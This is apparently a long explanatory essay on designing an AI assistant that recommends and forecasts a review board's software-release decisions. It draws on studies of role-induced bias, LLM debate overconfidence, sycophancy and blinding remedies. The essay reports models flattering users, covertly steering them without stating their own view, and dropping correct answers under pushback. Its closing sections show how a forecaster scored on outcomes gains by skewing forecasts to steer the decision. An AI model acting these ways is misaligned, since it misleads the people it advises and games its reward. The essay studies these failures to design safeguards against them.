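Because the two groups had the same materials, the 30-point gap, which has a margin of error of 11 points, means that at least one group was wrong on average. It doesn't show which side was further from the truth, because nobody knows the right probability. Spamann points out that the gap is consistent with 70 percent of the students being unbiased.

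Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because earlier experiments found that people go on favouring a side after they no longer have any reason to. They may do so because they have already fitted the evidence into one coherent story. If something similar happens in a language model, telling the assistant that its job as an advocate is over won't restore its earlier view of the board.

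Practising lawyers also misjudge their chances. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial what minimum outcome they would consider a win and how likely they were to achieve it. Their average estimate was 64.3 percent, but 56.8 percent of them succeeded. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs, civil defendants, prosecutors and criminal defendants all overestimated their chances on average. Those with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the rest.

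This is weaker evidence about roles than the experiments provide, because lawyers choose many of their cases, and overconfidence in their own ability would produce the same pattern. Lawyers can also affect the outcomes they predict, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues contrast them with weather forecasters, who can't affect the weather. The assistant can likewise affect the outcome when it forecasts what a person will decide after hearing its advice, but not when it forecasts what they would decide without it.

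### Language models in a debate

Language models seem to have the same problem when they predict how well their own arguments will be received. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a carbon market. Each debate had three rounds, and after each speech, the model that gave it privately stated its chance of winning.

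| Setting | Average stated chance after the opening speech | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, with a note that each has exactly a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Two copies, with a request to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100 percent and average 50. In most settings, the models' average estimate started well above 50 percent, and hearing the other side's case made them more confident.

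In 61.7 percent of the debates between different models, both sides finished by claiming more than a 75 percent chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen also give 61.7 percent as the share of all 240 debates in the main experiments in which both sides finished above 50 percent. That second figure is too low because it omits debates in which one side finished above 75 percent and the other between 51 and 75. According to their full table, the correct share is 87.5 percent.

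The rise from 50.0 to 57.1 percent also needs careful reading, because the averages combine models that behaved differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max started at 36 and 43 percent. They account for about half of the rise, and part of their movement was towards the correct answer. Two others, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, finished where they had started. So a reminder of the true odds worked quite well for some models.

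Another problem is that the models reported their confidence by placing bets, and the betting rules were not a proper scoring rule. A model that took the stakes literally would have bet everything or nothing, whatever its exact probability of winning. The prompts described the bets as a measure of the chance of winning, and most of the models treated them that way, but the bets are a rougher measure of confidence than a direct forecast would be.

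All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. But newer models have not improved much on a related weakness, bias when acting as judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of this bias, including whether an answer's position affects the verdict. The median of five 2026 models changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. A developer who wants to know how much a current assistant overrates its own memos will have to measure it.

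### Bias through the choice of facts

An advocate can distort a forecast if the forecaster relies on the advocate's summary of the evidence. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025), two language models summarised 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court several times, each time in a different role: judge, prosecutor, lawyer for one of the parties, or no role. The summaries they wrote as defence or private lawyers were longer than those they wrote as judges, but included fewer of the facts in the ruling. Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw the same pattern in a sample of ten cases.

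Some of this comes from following the prompts, which asked those lawyers for arguments that supported the client and facts to back them up, but asked the judge for a summary of the facts. The lawyers' summaries also favoured the client only slightly. In criminal cases, the defence summaries included favourable facts at a rate one to four percentage points higher than unfavourable ones. For summaries written in no role, the difference was nearly five points. All these differences are smaller than the variation between versions of the test, so the ranking means little, but there is no sign that leaving out the role makes a summary neutral.

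A single omission could distort a forecast of the board's decision. Suppose the board released twice last year with faults much like the ones in this week's test reports. This fact doesn't help the argument for delay, so an advocate of delay may leave it out of its summary. A forecaster that reads only the summary will underestimate the chance of release, even though it has never argued for anything itself.

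### Warnings and lists of weaknesses

The easiest remedy is to tell the forecaster to be neutral, but this doesn't seem to help much. Babcock and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people who had heard about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Their predictions were as biased as anyone's. Spamann reminded some of his students that they had been advocates and that he now wanted the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 31 points without the reminder and 26 points with it. The margin of error on the 26-point gap is also 26 points, so the reminder might have helped a fair amount, but a designer shouldn't count on such a reminder in the assistant's instructions.

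Making people list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, at least once. For the 1997 experiment, 98 business students negotiated in pairs over the motorcycle accident, and about half the pairs first had to write these lists. The plaintiff's and defendant's predictions of the award differed by an average of $4,676 in those pairs and $21,783 in the others. Of the pairs that wrote lists, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. The instructions also warned that people tend to overlook such weaknesses, but a warning alone had not helped before, so the list probably made the difference. With so few pairs, the true average gap after listing weaknesses could still be well over $10,000.

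Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried nearly the same thing with practising lawyers. They asked 212 of them to give reasons why they might fall short of their goal, and then to estimate the probability of meeting it. Eighteen declined to give a reason. The average forecast was 64.3 percent, the same as for the lawyers who had not given reasons first.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers are more invested in a real case than students are in an invented one, so their views are harder to change. The lawyers had also chosen a goal before they thought about obstacles, and may have adjusted too little from their first impression of it. Two further explanations seem plausible. The students had just read the file, so a weakness they wrote down might have been new to them, whereas a lawyer who has worked on a case for months already knows its weak points and has probably prepared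 answers to them. The requests also differed slightly. The students had to criticise their own case, but about a quarter of the lawyers who gave reasons began with the judge or jury, which is a reason one might lose even with a good case.

An assistant has no career or client at stake, which makes it more like the students. But if it has just written a competent memo for delay, it has already answered the main objections, and when asked for weaknesses it may recall those answers along with the objections. The last row of the debate table suggests that asking for weaknesses has a limited benefit. Asking models to consider how the opponent could win reduced the rise in confidence from 11 points to 3, but they still started out 67 percent confident of beating a copy of themselves.

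Spamann mentions a more structured exercise from a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer, which eliminated the bias by asking people for each input to a probability calculation and then showing them the result. For the review board, the inputs could be counts of past decisions. Suppose the board has made 40 comparable decisions, 30 of them releases. Test reports as worrying as this week's came before 6 of the releases and 4 of the delays. The board therefore released in 6 of the 10 cases with reports like these, which gives a probability of 0.60. An assistant that forecasts 0.45 instead has to explain which count is misleading or what is different about Friday. It could still skew the forecast slightly through its choice of comparable decisions, and ten cases aren't many, but an auditor can check both.

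### Forecasting before taking a side

All those remedies are meant to correct a forecaster that has already taken a side. Getting the forecast before it takes one would be better. Babcock and colleagues found no bias in people who learned which side they were on only after reading the accident file, just before negotiating. They saw little practical use for this, because people in a real accident know from the start whether they are the victim. Spamann's students all argued before they predicted, so his experiment doesn't show whether an early, neutral prediction would have stayed neutral after they argued, and he calls for research on this.

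A designer has more control than a court does, and can have the assistant read the file and seal its forecast of 0.60 before anybody asks it for a recommendation. The sealed number should then stand, because the early forecast may offer little protection if the assistant can revise it after writing the memo.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked models to decide legal appeals from the facts alone, then showed them an argument for the opposite result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the facts and the argument, it departed from its original decision in 11 percent of trials. When the conversation also included that decision, it did so in 55 percent. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, since the argument now looked like a user disagreeing with the model. For GPT-5.1, including the decision lowered the rate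 from 17 percent to 11 percent. So keeping a model's earlier answer in the conversation may make the model either more or less likely to stick to it.

Using one conversation for both jobs has another drawback. An assistant that has just forecast a release will still see that forecast when it decides what to recommend.

### A separate forecaster

Both problems go away if one instance of the model writes the memo and another makes the forecast, in a conversation that contains neither the memo nor any mention of a side. Human advocates can't forget their work on a case, so their nearest equivalent is an outside opinion, which Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommend for law firms, especially for senior partners who rarely get one. They also warn that lawyers may dismiss an opinion they don't like, so the instance that writes the memo should not be able to edit the forecast.

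A new instance of the same model has the same opinions. If the model finds the case for delay obvious, the forecaster may expect the board to agree, even though nobody has asked it to argue. A different model helps only to the extent that its opinions differ. The separation also fails if the forecaster can see what the other instance is working on through shared memory. Cho and colleagues recommend that systems avoid silently carrying an assumed role from one task to the next.

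A forecaster's instructions can accidentally give it a role. *Judge AI* (2026) had GPT decide an appeal as a judge, then asked it as a legal scholar whether the lower court had been right. When precedent called for a reversal, GPT disagreed with the lower court much more often as a scholar than as a judge. The scholar prompt was also the only one under which sympathy measurably swayed GPT, as it had swayed human judges in an earlier experiment. Telling the forecaster to play a board member and vote is therefore risky. The designer should instead ask it how the board will vote, and let it use the board's minutes.

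Separating the instances makes the file more important, because a slanted file would carry the argument from one to the other. The safest shared file consists of the original test reports and minutes. If these are too long, someone other than the advocate should summarise them, preferably before anyone settles on a recommendation. Cho and colleagues suggest checking a summary for omissions before passing it to the next stage. In the board's case, a checker could list the main facts in the originals that favour release and those that favour delay, then count how many of each the summary includes.

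None of these studies tested the full arrangement on forecasts of a committee's decision. The case for it rests on the accident experiment, in which people who read the file without having a side showed no bias, and on the fact that an argument can't influence a forecaster that never sees it. It also takes little extra work, since the developer only has to run the model twice.

### Should the forecaster read the memo?

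The forecaster should predict the unadvised decision without reading the memo. It must read the memo to predict the advised decision, because otherwise its forecast would still be 0.60. But reading the memo exposes the forecaster to the argument again.

Suttle and Lillis measured how much skilled argument sways language models. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or versions of models decided the cases. If only the merits mattered, each advocate would win about half the time, since each argued both sides. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judging model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

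Being moved by a good argument isn't always an error. Advocates who had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case did slightly better than those who hadn't, so the legal content mattered as well as the style. A review board will also respond to a well-written memo. The forecaster has to estimate how much these particular members will respond, and its own reaction is a poor guide. The members may, for example, have heard the same argument at the last three meetings. If the memo persuades the forecaster to predict 0.30 when the true chance is 0.45, the error is as large as the one at the start of this section.

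Some models are much better suited to judging arguments than others. When Suttle and Lillis showed judges an argument for only one side, Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on abandoned its original decision in 93 percent of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, did so in 7 percent. But the model that skilled advocates sway least isn't necessarily the best choice. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, was the least affected by the difference between strong and weak advocates, but the most affected by the order of the two arguments, which should be irrelevant. Reversing the order changed its decision in 58 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it apparently couldn't tell which argument was better.

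These results suggest making the advised forecast in two steps. One instance reads the shared file and seals a forecast of 0.60. A second instance receives the file, that number and the memo, and estimates only how far the memo will move the board. It should start from the board's record. If the board has released about 15 points less often after past memos for delay than in similar cases where the draw withheld them, 15 points is the natural starting estimate. A 30-point shift would need a reason specific to this memo, such as a new test result that the members haven't seen. With so few withheld cases the record will be rough, but unlike the forecaster's own admiration for the memo, it is evidence about the board.

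Giving the second instance the best case for release would also help, since someone at the meeting will probably make that case. The designer can run the forecast twice, with the two arguments in opposite orders, and average the results. If one order gives 0.41 and the other 0.49, the average is 0.45, and the 0.08 difference is a reason to be cautious about relying on it.

### What the bias looks like in use

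In a single forecast, the bias is easiest to spot in the explanation. Suppose an assistant predicts that the board will probably delay a release. If the reason it gives is that an outage would be very damaging, it is arguing for delay. Evidence about the board would be that two members who voted for the last release have since asked for longer tests. When an assistant's explanations read like its memos, its forecasts probably reflect its own opinion of what the board should do.

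Over many decisions, an ordinary calibration check can miss the bias completely. Take 100 decisions for which the assistant sealed an advised forecast of 0.60. In 50 of them it had argued for delay, and the board released in 35. In the other 50 it had argued for release, and the board released in 25. The board released 60 times out of 100, just as forecast, so the assistant looks perfectly calibrated. In fact it was ten points too low whenever it argued for delay and ten points too high whenever it argued for release. To find this, the developer has to check calibration separately for each recommendation. (A more direct test is to swap the side that the assistant argues and see whether the forecast moves.)

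The check must use the forecasts as the assistant originally recorded them. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues called the lawyers back after their cases had ended, about 66 percent said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57 percent had achieved the goal they wrote down beforehand. A lawyer who wrongly remembers meeting the goal has no reason to forecast differently next time.

The practical harm often comes from steps the advocate fails to take. In the 1997 accident experiment, the predictions of pairs who settled differed by an average of $6,562, compared with $41,800 for pairs who didn't settle. People who expect the judge to agree with them see little reason to compromise. Similarly, an assistant that overestimates how likely its memo is to persuade the board may leave out the fallback of releasing to a few customers first. If the board then rejects delay, it may release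 to everyone, even though some members would have voted for the smaller release if the memo had offered it.

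## Keeping the expected choice from distorting the recommendation

Suppose the chair of the review board wrote to the assistant on Monday that most members were leaning towards release. The message is strong evidence for the decision forecast. If the chair has sent such a message before 80 percent of past releases and 20 percent of past delays, this one should raise the forecast probability of release from 0.60 to 0.86.

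The message should usually not change the recommendation. The case for delay is that a release on Friday has a 0.30 chance of causing a serious outage, compared with 0.10 after a four-week wait. If members lean towards release because they have promised customers a date, they would do so whether or not the software was sound, so their preference doesn't change the 0.30 estimate.

The exception is a lean that reflects something the assistant doesn't know. For example, several members may have spoken to the engineers on Sunday and learned that the worst fault in the test reports is already fixed. Suppose members with this kind of information lean towards release 90 percent of the time when a release would go well, and 45 percent of the time when it would cause an outage. The assistant should then lower its estimate of the chance of an outage from 0.30 to 0.18. If the chance of an outage after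 waiting is still 0.10, delay is worth it only if an outage would be at least about 13 times as bad as the wait, compared with five times before.

Even then, the assistant should ask for the reason behind the board's lean instead of following it. It can check whether the engineers fixed the fault. If it recommends release only because the board leans that way, the board may take this as independent support and count its own knowledge twice. A lean can also reflect values. The board knows better than the assistant how much a four-week wait would hurt, and a good recommendation takes that into account.

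*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to favour what the user believes or wants beyond what the evidence warrants. The last part of that definition makes it hard to measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five ways of measuring it in the literature and warn that researchers can easily confuse it with personalization. An assistant that recommends release to a board leaning that way may be flattering the board, or it may have understood what the board cares about. (A reward for accurate forecasts adds a separate reason to argue for the lean, but a recommendation can go wrong without one.)

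### Giving in and steering covertly

An assistant can also push the board away from its lean without admitting it. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing*, measured both failures in six models, using 220 questions on which reasonable people disagree. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far to rely on AI. Each had two opposing answers. The researchers asked each question in four ways, always in a new conversation:

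- *Forced choice*: the model sees both answers and has to pick one. The researchers treated its usual pick as its own position.
- *Advocacy*: the user asks for the strongest good-faith argument for one answer.
- *Hypothetical*: the user has been asked the question, leans towards one answer and wants help thinking it through.
- *Advice*: the user has to make the decision, leans towards one option and wants the same help.

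For the last three, the researchers ran a version for each answer. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 on how strongly it supported one side, with positive scores for the side the tested model had picked. *Own influence* is the average of the two versions' scores, and *ask influence* is half the gap between them.

Suppose a model's own position is that the board should delay. Its reply scores +3 when the board leans towards delay and +1 when the board leans towards release. These scores give an own influence of 2 and an ask influence of 1, so the replies favour delay in both cases, but a little less firmly when the board disagrees. Scores of +3 and −3 would give an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 3, which would mean the replies simply matched what the board already thought.

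When asked to advocate, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength. Ask influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and own influence was close to zero. The hypothetical produced very different results, shown here for the public policy questions.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
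| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly agreed with the user. Grok's replies favored its own view much more strongly. All six of its replies on whether governments should cancel student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict, Sonnet because it mostly had no strong position and Muse because it left its positions out of its replies. In the forced choice, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent.

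In the advice framing, ask influence fell by another half point on average across all topics, while own influence stayed about the same. For every model, own influence was more than four times as large on moral questions as on policy questions.

An honest adviser who thinks the board should delay will say so whatever the board wants to hear, so a high own influence isn't a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when the board can't tell that it is reading an opinion. In the hypothetical, 31 percent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and 85 percent of those never stated a view of the model's own. One-sided criticism appeared in 46 percent of replies when the user leaned against the model's position, but in 16 percent when the user agreed with it.

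The 85 percent figure somewhat overstates the secrecy because it includes blunt replies. Grok almost never presented its verdicts as its own opinion, but anyone who reads "No" at the top of a reply will notice the disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a better example of covert steering when asked whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several. It favored one. It offered to "pressure-test" the idea for users on both sides, then told those who preferred several that their case was weak for small teams and told those who preferred one about its strengths. Both replies supported a single repository, with scores of +2.5 and +2.0, but a user who saw only one reply would probably have thought it fair.

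A model that agrees with a user may still favor the opposite position. Ministral followed users' political leans almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could identify its own side with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent. The researchers then altered this activity to push against the model's own position. Qwen's average score on the hypothetical went from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's also reversed, although about half of its replies were garbled when the change was applied at full strength. Muse's score barely changed. When the models were arguing an assigned side, the same change made almost no difference. A designer can therefore find out what the assistant would recommend by asking it in a new conversation, before anyone mentions what the board wants.

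The study was limited to one English wording for each framing and to models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and it never tested a user who asked for help without saying which way they leaned. Its questions also have no correct answers, whereas the answer to the board's question depends partly on how likely an outage is.

### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward models for agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on 41,783 examples from three collections of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and most often the two responses were equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user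 had made a true claim. A model might still learn from such data that agreeing is rewarded in general. However, in one collection of votes by real chatbot users, the margin for agreeable responses reached 23.4 points on moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader labeled invalid.

Developers also train models with AI judges, which can add to the problem. When the researchers told a judge to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness, the small model they trained agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when they told the judge to play those values down. However, they had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

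Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Even a conversation with a different user raised it, but long impersonal text slightly lowered it.

This is awkward for the review board because the minutes of its past meetings are effectively a profile of the board. The instance that forecasts the vote needs the minutes, but the one that writes the recommendation should get the test reports with either no minutes or a copy that leaves out members' votes and opinions.

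Going back and forth with a user adds more pressure. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models, all now old, whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of the answers, while telling the model it was wrong changed 15.5 to 34 percent. Because this user contradicted every answer, the user was right whenever the model was wrong. But the models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4 percent of trials and a wrong one in only 6.1 percent.

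Jittham reports that average accuracy fell 6.2 points, from 60.4 to 54.2 percent. The changed answers alone should have lowered it by about 13 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but all six models did get worse. An assistant that redrafts its memo after every round of comments from board members faces the same pressure each time.

### The cost of training it away

A developer could try to train the assistant to resist users' opinions, but Shapira, Cheng and Orgad give a reason for caution in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). They argue that a model needs to revise its answers in light of new information in the conversation, and that deferring to a user's false claim is a case of doing this badly.

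One study gave four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which suggests that it wasn't simply trying to please the user.

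Models that were less likely to accept users' suggestions were also less likely to accept better evidence. In a test where half the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to accept information from reliable sources.

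The researchers traced part of the cause to specific weights in two small open models. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general ability hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. When the researchers selected weights using only examples of reliable sources, about a third matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70 to 85 percent overlap, so sycophancy and accepting credible corrections depend only partly on the same weights.

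The chair's message might contain both a preference, "we'd like to release", and evidence, "the engineers fixed the fault on Sunday". An assistant trained to resist the preference might also neglect the evidence. Its forecast might then stay at 0.60 when the message justifies 0.86, although Shapira and colleagues didn't test forecasts. They found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or moral validation, so the trade-off may be smaller for the parts of a recommendation that depend on values. Still, controlling what each instance reads looks safer than making one model generally resistant to what users say.

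### Slanted advice can still help

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that sycophantic advice moved people away from the choice they were already leaning towards, the opposite of what most experts expect. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with an AI for a few minutes. The chatbot behaved either like an ordinary consumer product or more sycophantically.

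The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's lean. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3 percent of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that the gap would grow. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 percent of considerations favoured the user's lean, and the gap was about the same as with no chat.

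Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a slanted adviser passes on useful information, and that people who expect the slant can correct for it. If a board knows that its assistant always rates the favoured option ten points too high, it can subtract ten. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational.

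To correct for a slant, a board also has to know how large it is, and the slant varied widely among the six models in *Advising or Convincing*. A board that switched models would have to learn the new model's slant. And if an assistant endorses release whenever the board leans toward it, the endorsement contains no information for the board to recover.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it. The paper's 2025 preprint describes one experiment in which 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot.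 On a seven-point scale, those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than those who got a less agreeable one. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

These results are compatible, because a sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still worse than a straightforward one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that making their chatbot more sycophantic widened the gap between participants by about 0.18 standard deviations, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results.

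The difference in comparisons may also explain why participants in the *Science* research preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful. The sycophantic chatbot in the quarrel experiment was about as agreeable as commercial models, and people may like that much agreement but not want more.

The chatbots also differed in what they could offer. One that helps with a tax bill can supply facts the user lacks, but one that hears about a quarrel knows only one side of it. People can't correct for a slant they don't notice, and Powers Health's *Want a bootlicking yes man* (2026), a news report on the *Science* paper, says that participants had trouble telling when an AI was being too agreeable.

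An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how unnoticed slant can mislead even a careful reasoner. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to guess the rule behind them while a chatbot supplied more examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8, 10 and 12 will become more confident, although the chatbot may have picked those numbers to fit the guess. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw even numbers chosen regardless of their guess.

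The review board has test reports, so its assistant can contribute facts, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. But some members may have planned the release themselves, which puts them a little closer to someone describing their own quarrel. A slanted memo would probably be better than no memo, but that is a low standard, because the board most needs the assistant when the board is leaning toward the wrong choice.

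### Hiding the lean

Telling the assistant to ignore what the board wants is the easiest remedy, but it works badly. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two older models 60 disputes between people such as roommates or co-workers. The models always saw both sides' full accounts, and only the labels showing which side was the user's changed. On average, labeling a party as the user multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would side with them by more than 10,000. These were one-word answers, so the effect on a long memo may be much smaller. Telling the model not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. Asking it what it would have said if it hadn't known which side was the user's reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

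A copy of the model that sees only "Person D" and "Person Q" can't favour the user, because it doesn't know which of them is the user. For the board, one instance would write the recommendation from a file that doesn't reveal which way the board is leaning. The board should read that recommendation directly. When Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 the blinded copy's answer and let it make the final decision, it followed the copy 83 percent of the time when the answer favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't.

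The model also shouldn't be responsible for blinding itself. The two models rarely consulted a copy about a dispute, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. In a similar test about ignoring a person's gender, a third of GPT-4.1's requests to its copy still contained gendered pronouns. The board's file could reveal the expected choice in the same way, for instance by including a plan for Friday's launch party.

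Hiding the board's lean from the model also withholds what the board knows and values. Members can restore some of this by listing facts missing from the file and saying how bad an outage and a four-week wait would be, without naming the option they prefer. A board that wants to release will probably still remember more facts in favour of releasing. The memo also can't address objections that weren't given to the model. Hiding the lean doesn't prevent covert steering either, since the model's own opinion can shape the memo as much as before.

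### Fixing the recommendation first

The assistant could instead record its recommendation before it learns which way the board leans, then read the members' views and write the full memo. This lets it respond to what members think, and the record shows whether its recommendation changed. If it changes from "delay" to "release", the memo has to justify the change with new information, such as the fix on Sunday, and not with the chair's enthusiasm.

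The weakness is that the assistant still has to revise its recommendation under pressure, and Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that seeing its earlier answer won't reliably help it resist that pressure.

A safer procedure is to give only the new fact to another instance that doesn't know the lean, and ask it for a recommendation. If that instance also recommends release, the fact was probably enough to justify the switch, but if it still recommends delay, the first instance probably switched to match the lean. This takes another run of the model, and it works only for reasons that someone can write down as facts or priorities. A member's hunch that the engineers are hiding something would be hard to pass on without revealing which way the member leans.

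### Stating the view and the influence

Requiring the assistant to state its own view, and how the lean affected that view, addresses covert steering more directly. Pradhan and colleagues argue for this kind of disclosure. Claude Sonnet 5 stated its own view in 42 percent of its critical replies to the hypothetical, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, so a model can learn to do it.

Disclosure tells the board that an opinion is influencing the advice, but it may not make the opinion less persuasive. Sonnet pushed users at least as strongly in replies that disclosed a view as in those that didn't. Pradhan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warnings about a sycophantic AI changed what people thought of it but didn't reliably reduce its influence.

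An assistant's account of how the lean affected it may also be wrong. Christian and Mazor's models couldn't work out what they would have said without knowing who the user was, so there is little reason to trust an assistant that says the board's views made no difference. It needs a blinded recommendation to compare with its own. With one, the memo to the board could include a statement like this:

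> I recommend a two-week delay. A copy of me that didn't know your views recommended four weeks, but I shortened it because you told me a customer's contract expires at the end of the month.

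## Rewarding honest forecasts of what each option would lead to

The case for delay rests on two conditional forecasts of an outage, 0.30 after a release and 0.10 after a four-week wait. A developer who wants these numbers to be right will probably want to reward accuracy, but only the forecast for the option the board chooses can be checked against what happens. If the board delays, the assistant could have written 0.60 for release without losing any reward.

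The assistant might also have a reason to exaggerate the danger of release. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest forecaster expects to score 0.21 if the board releases and 0.09 if it delays. An assistant scored only on the option the board takes expects to do better when the board delays, and exaggerating the danger of release makes delay more likely. In this case the assistant thinks delay is right anyway. But if delay would lose the company its largest customer, release might be the better choice, and rewarding accurate conditional forecasts would still give the assistant the same reason to push the board toward delay.

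### Markets that make the decision

The problem first came up in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a project manager who has to hire one of two developers. She opens one betting market on whether A would finish the project on time if hired, and another on whether B would. She hires the one with the better odds, settles the bets on that developer and cancels the others.

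Traders in such a market earn money by improving on the forecast before theirs, so they gain when the manager picks the option whose forecast was furthest off. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she reports this, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

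A single forecaster has a similar temptation even without a market. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave the standard example, which Hudson retells. A board wants a project to succeed, and always takes the option with the higher forecast chance of success. The actual chance is 0.50 under option A and 0.25 under option B. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. These scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

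| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Option taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | A | −0.693 |
| 0.20 (false) | 0.25 (honest) | B | −0.562 |

The second score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75. It is better because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's, which is 50-50, and the false forecast of 0.20 for A does not lower the score because the board never tries A.

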